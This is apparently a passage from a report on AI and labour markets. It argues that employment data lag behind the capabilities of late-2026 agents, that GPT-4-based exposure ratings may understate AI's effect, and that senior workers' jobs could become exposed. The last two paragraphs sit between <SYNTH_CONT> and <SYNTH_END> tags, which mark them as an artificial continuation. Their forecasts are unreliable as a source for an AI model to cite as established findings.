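None of the five countries has employment data showing the effects of the agents available in late 2026, which can carry out long projects with little supervision. Capabilities can change much faster than employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI's score on a set of software engineering tasks rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024. Employers need time to change their hiring plans, and the number of young workers then changes over several years.

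More capable agents could make the method less informative. GPT-4's ratings describe how language models could speed up tasks when that model was new. If agents now do work in occupations that the ratings class as less exposed, employment could fall in both groups, and the measured gap between them would shrink even as AI's total effect grew.

Experienced workers' employment has been stable so far, but newer AI agents that can plan and check their own work could take over some of the tasks that have protected senior staff. Dismissal law and works councils would then matter more than they have so far, because firms would be deciding whether to keep existing employees as well as whether to hire new ones.
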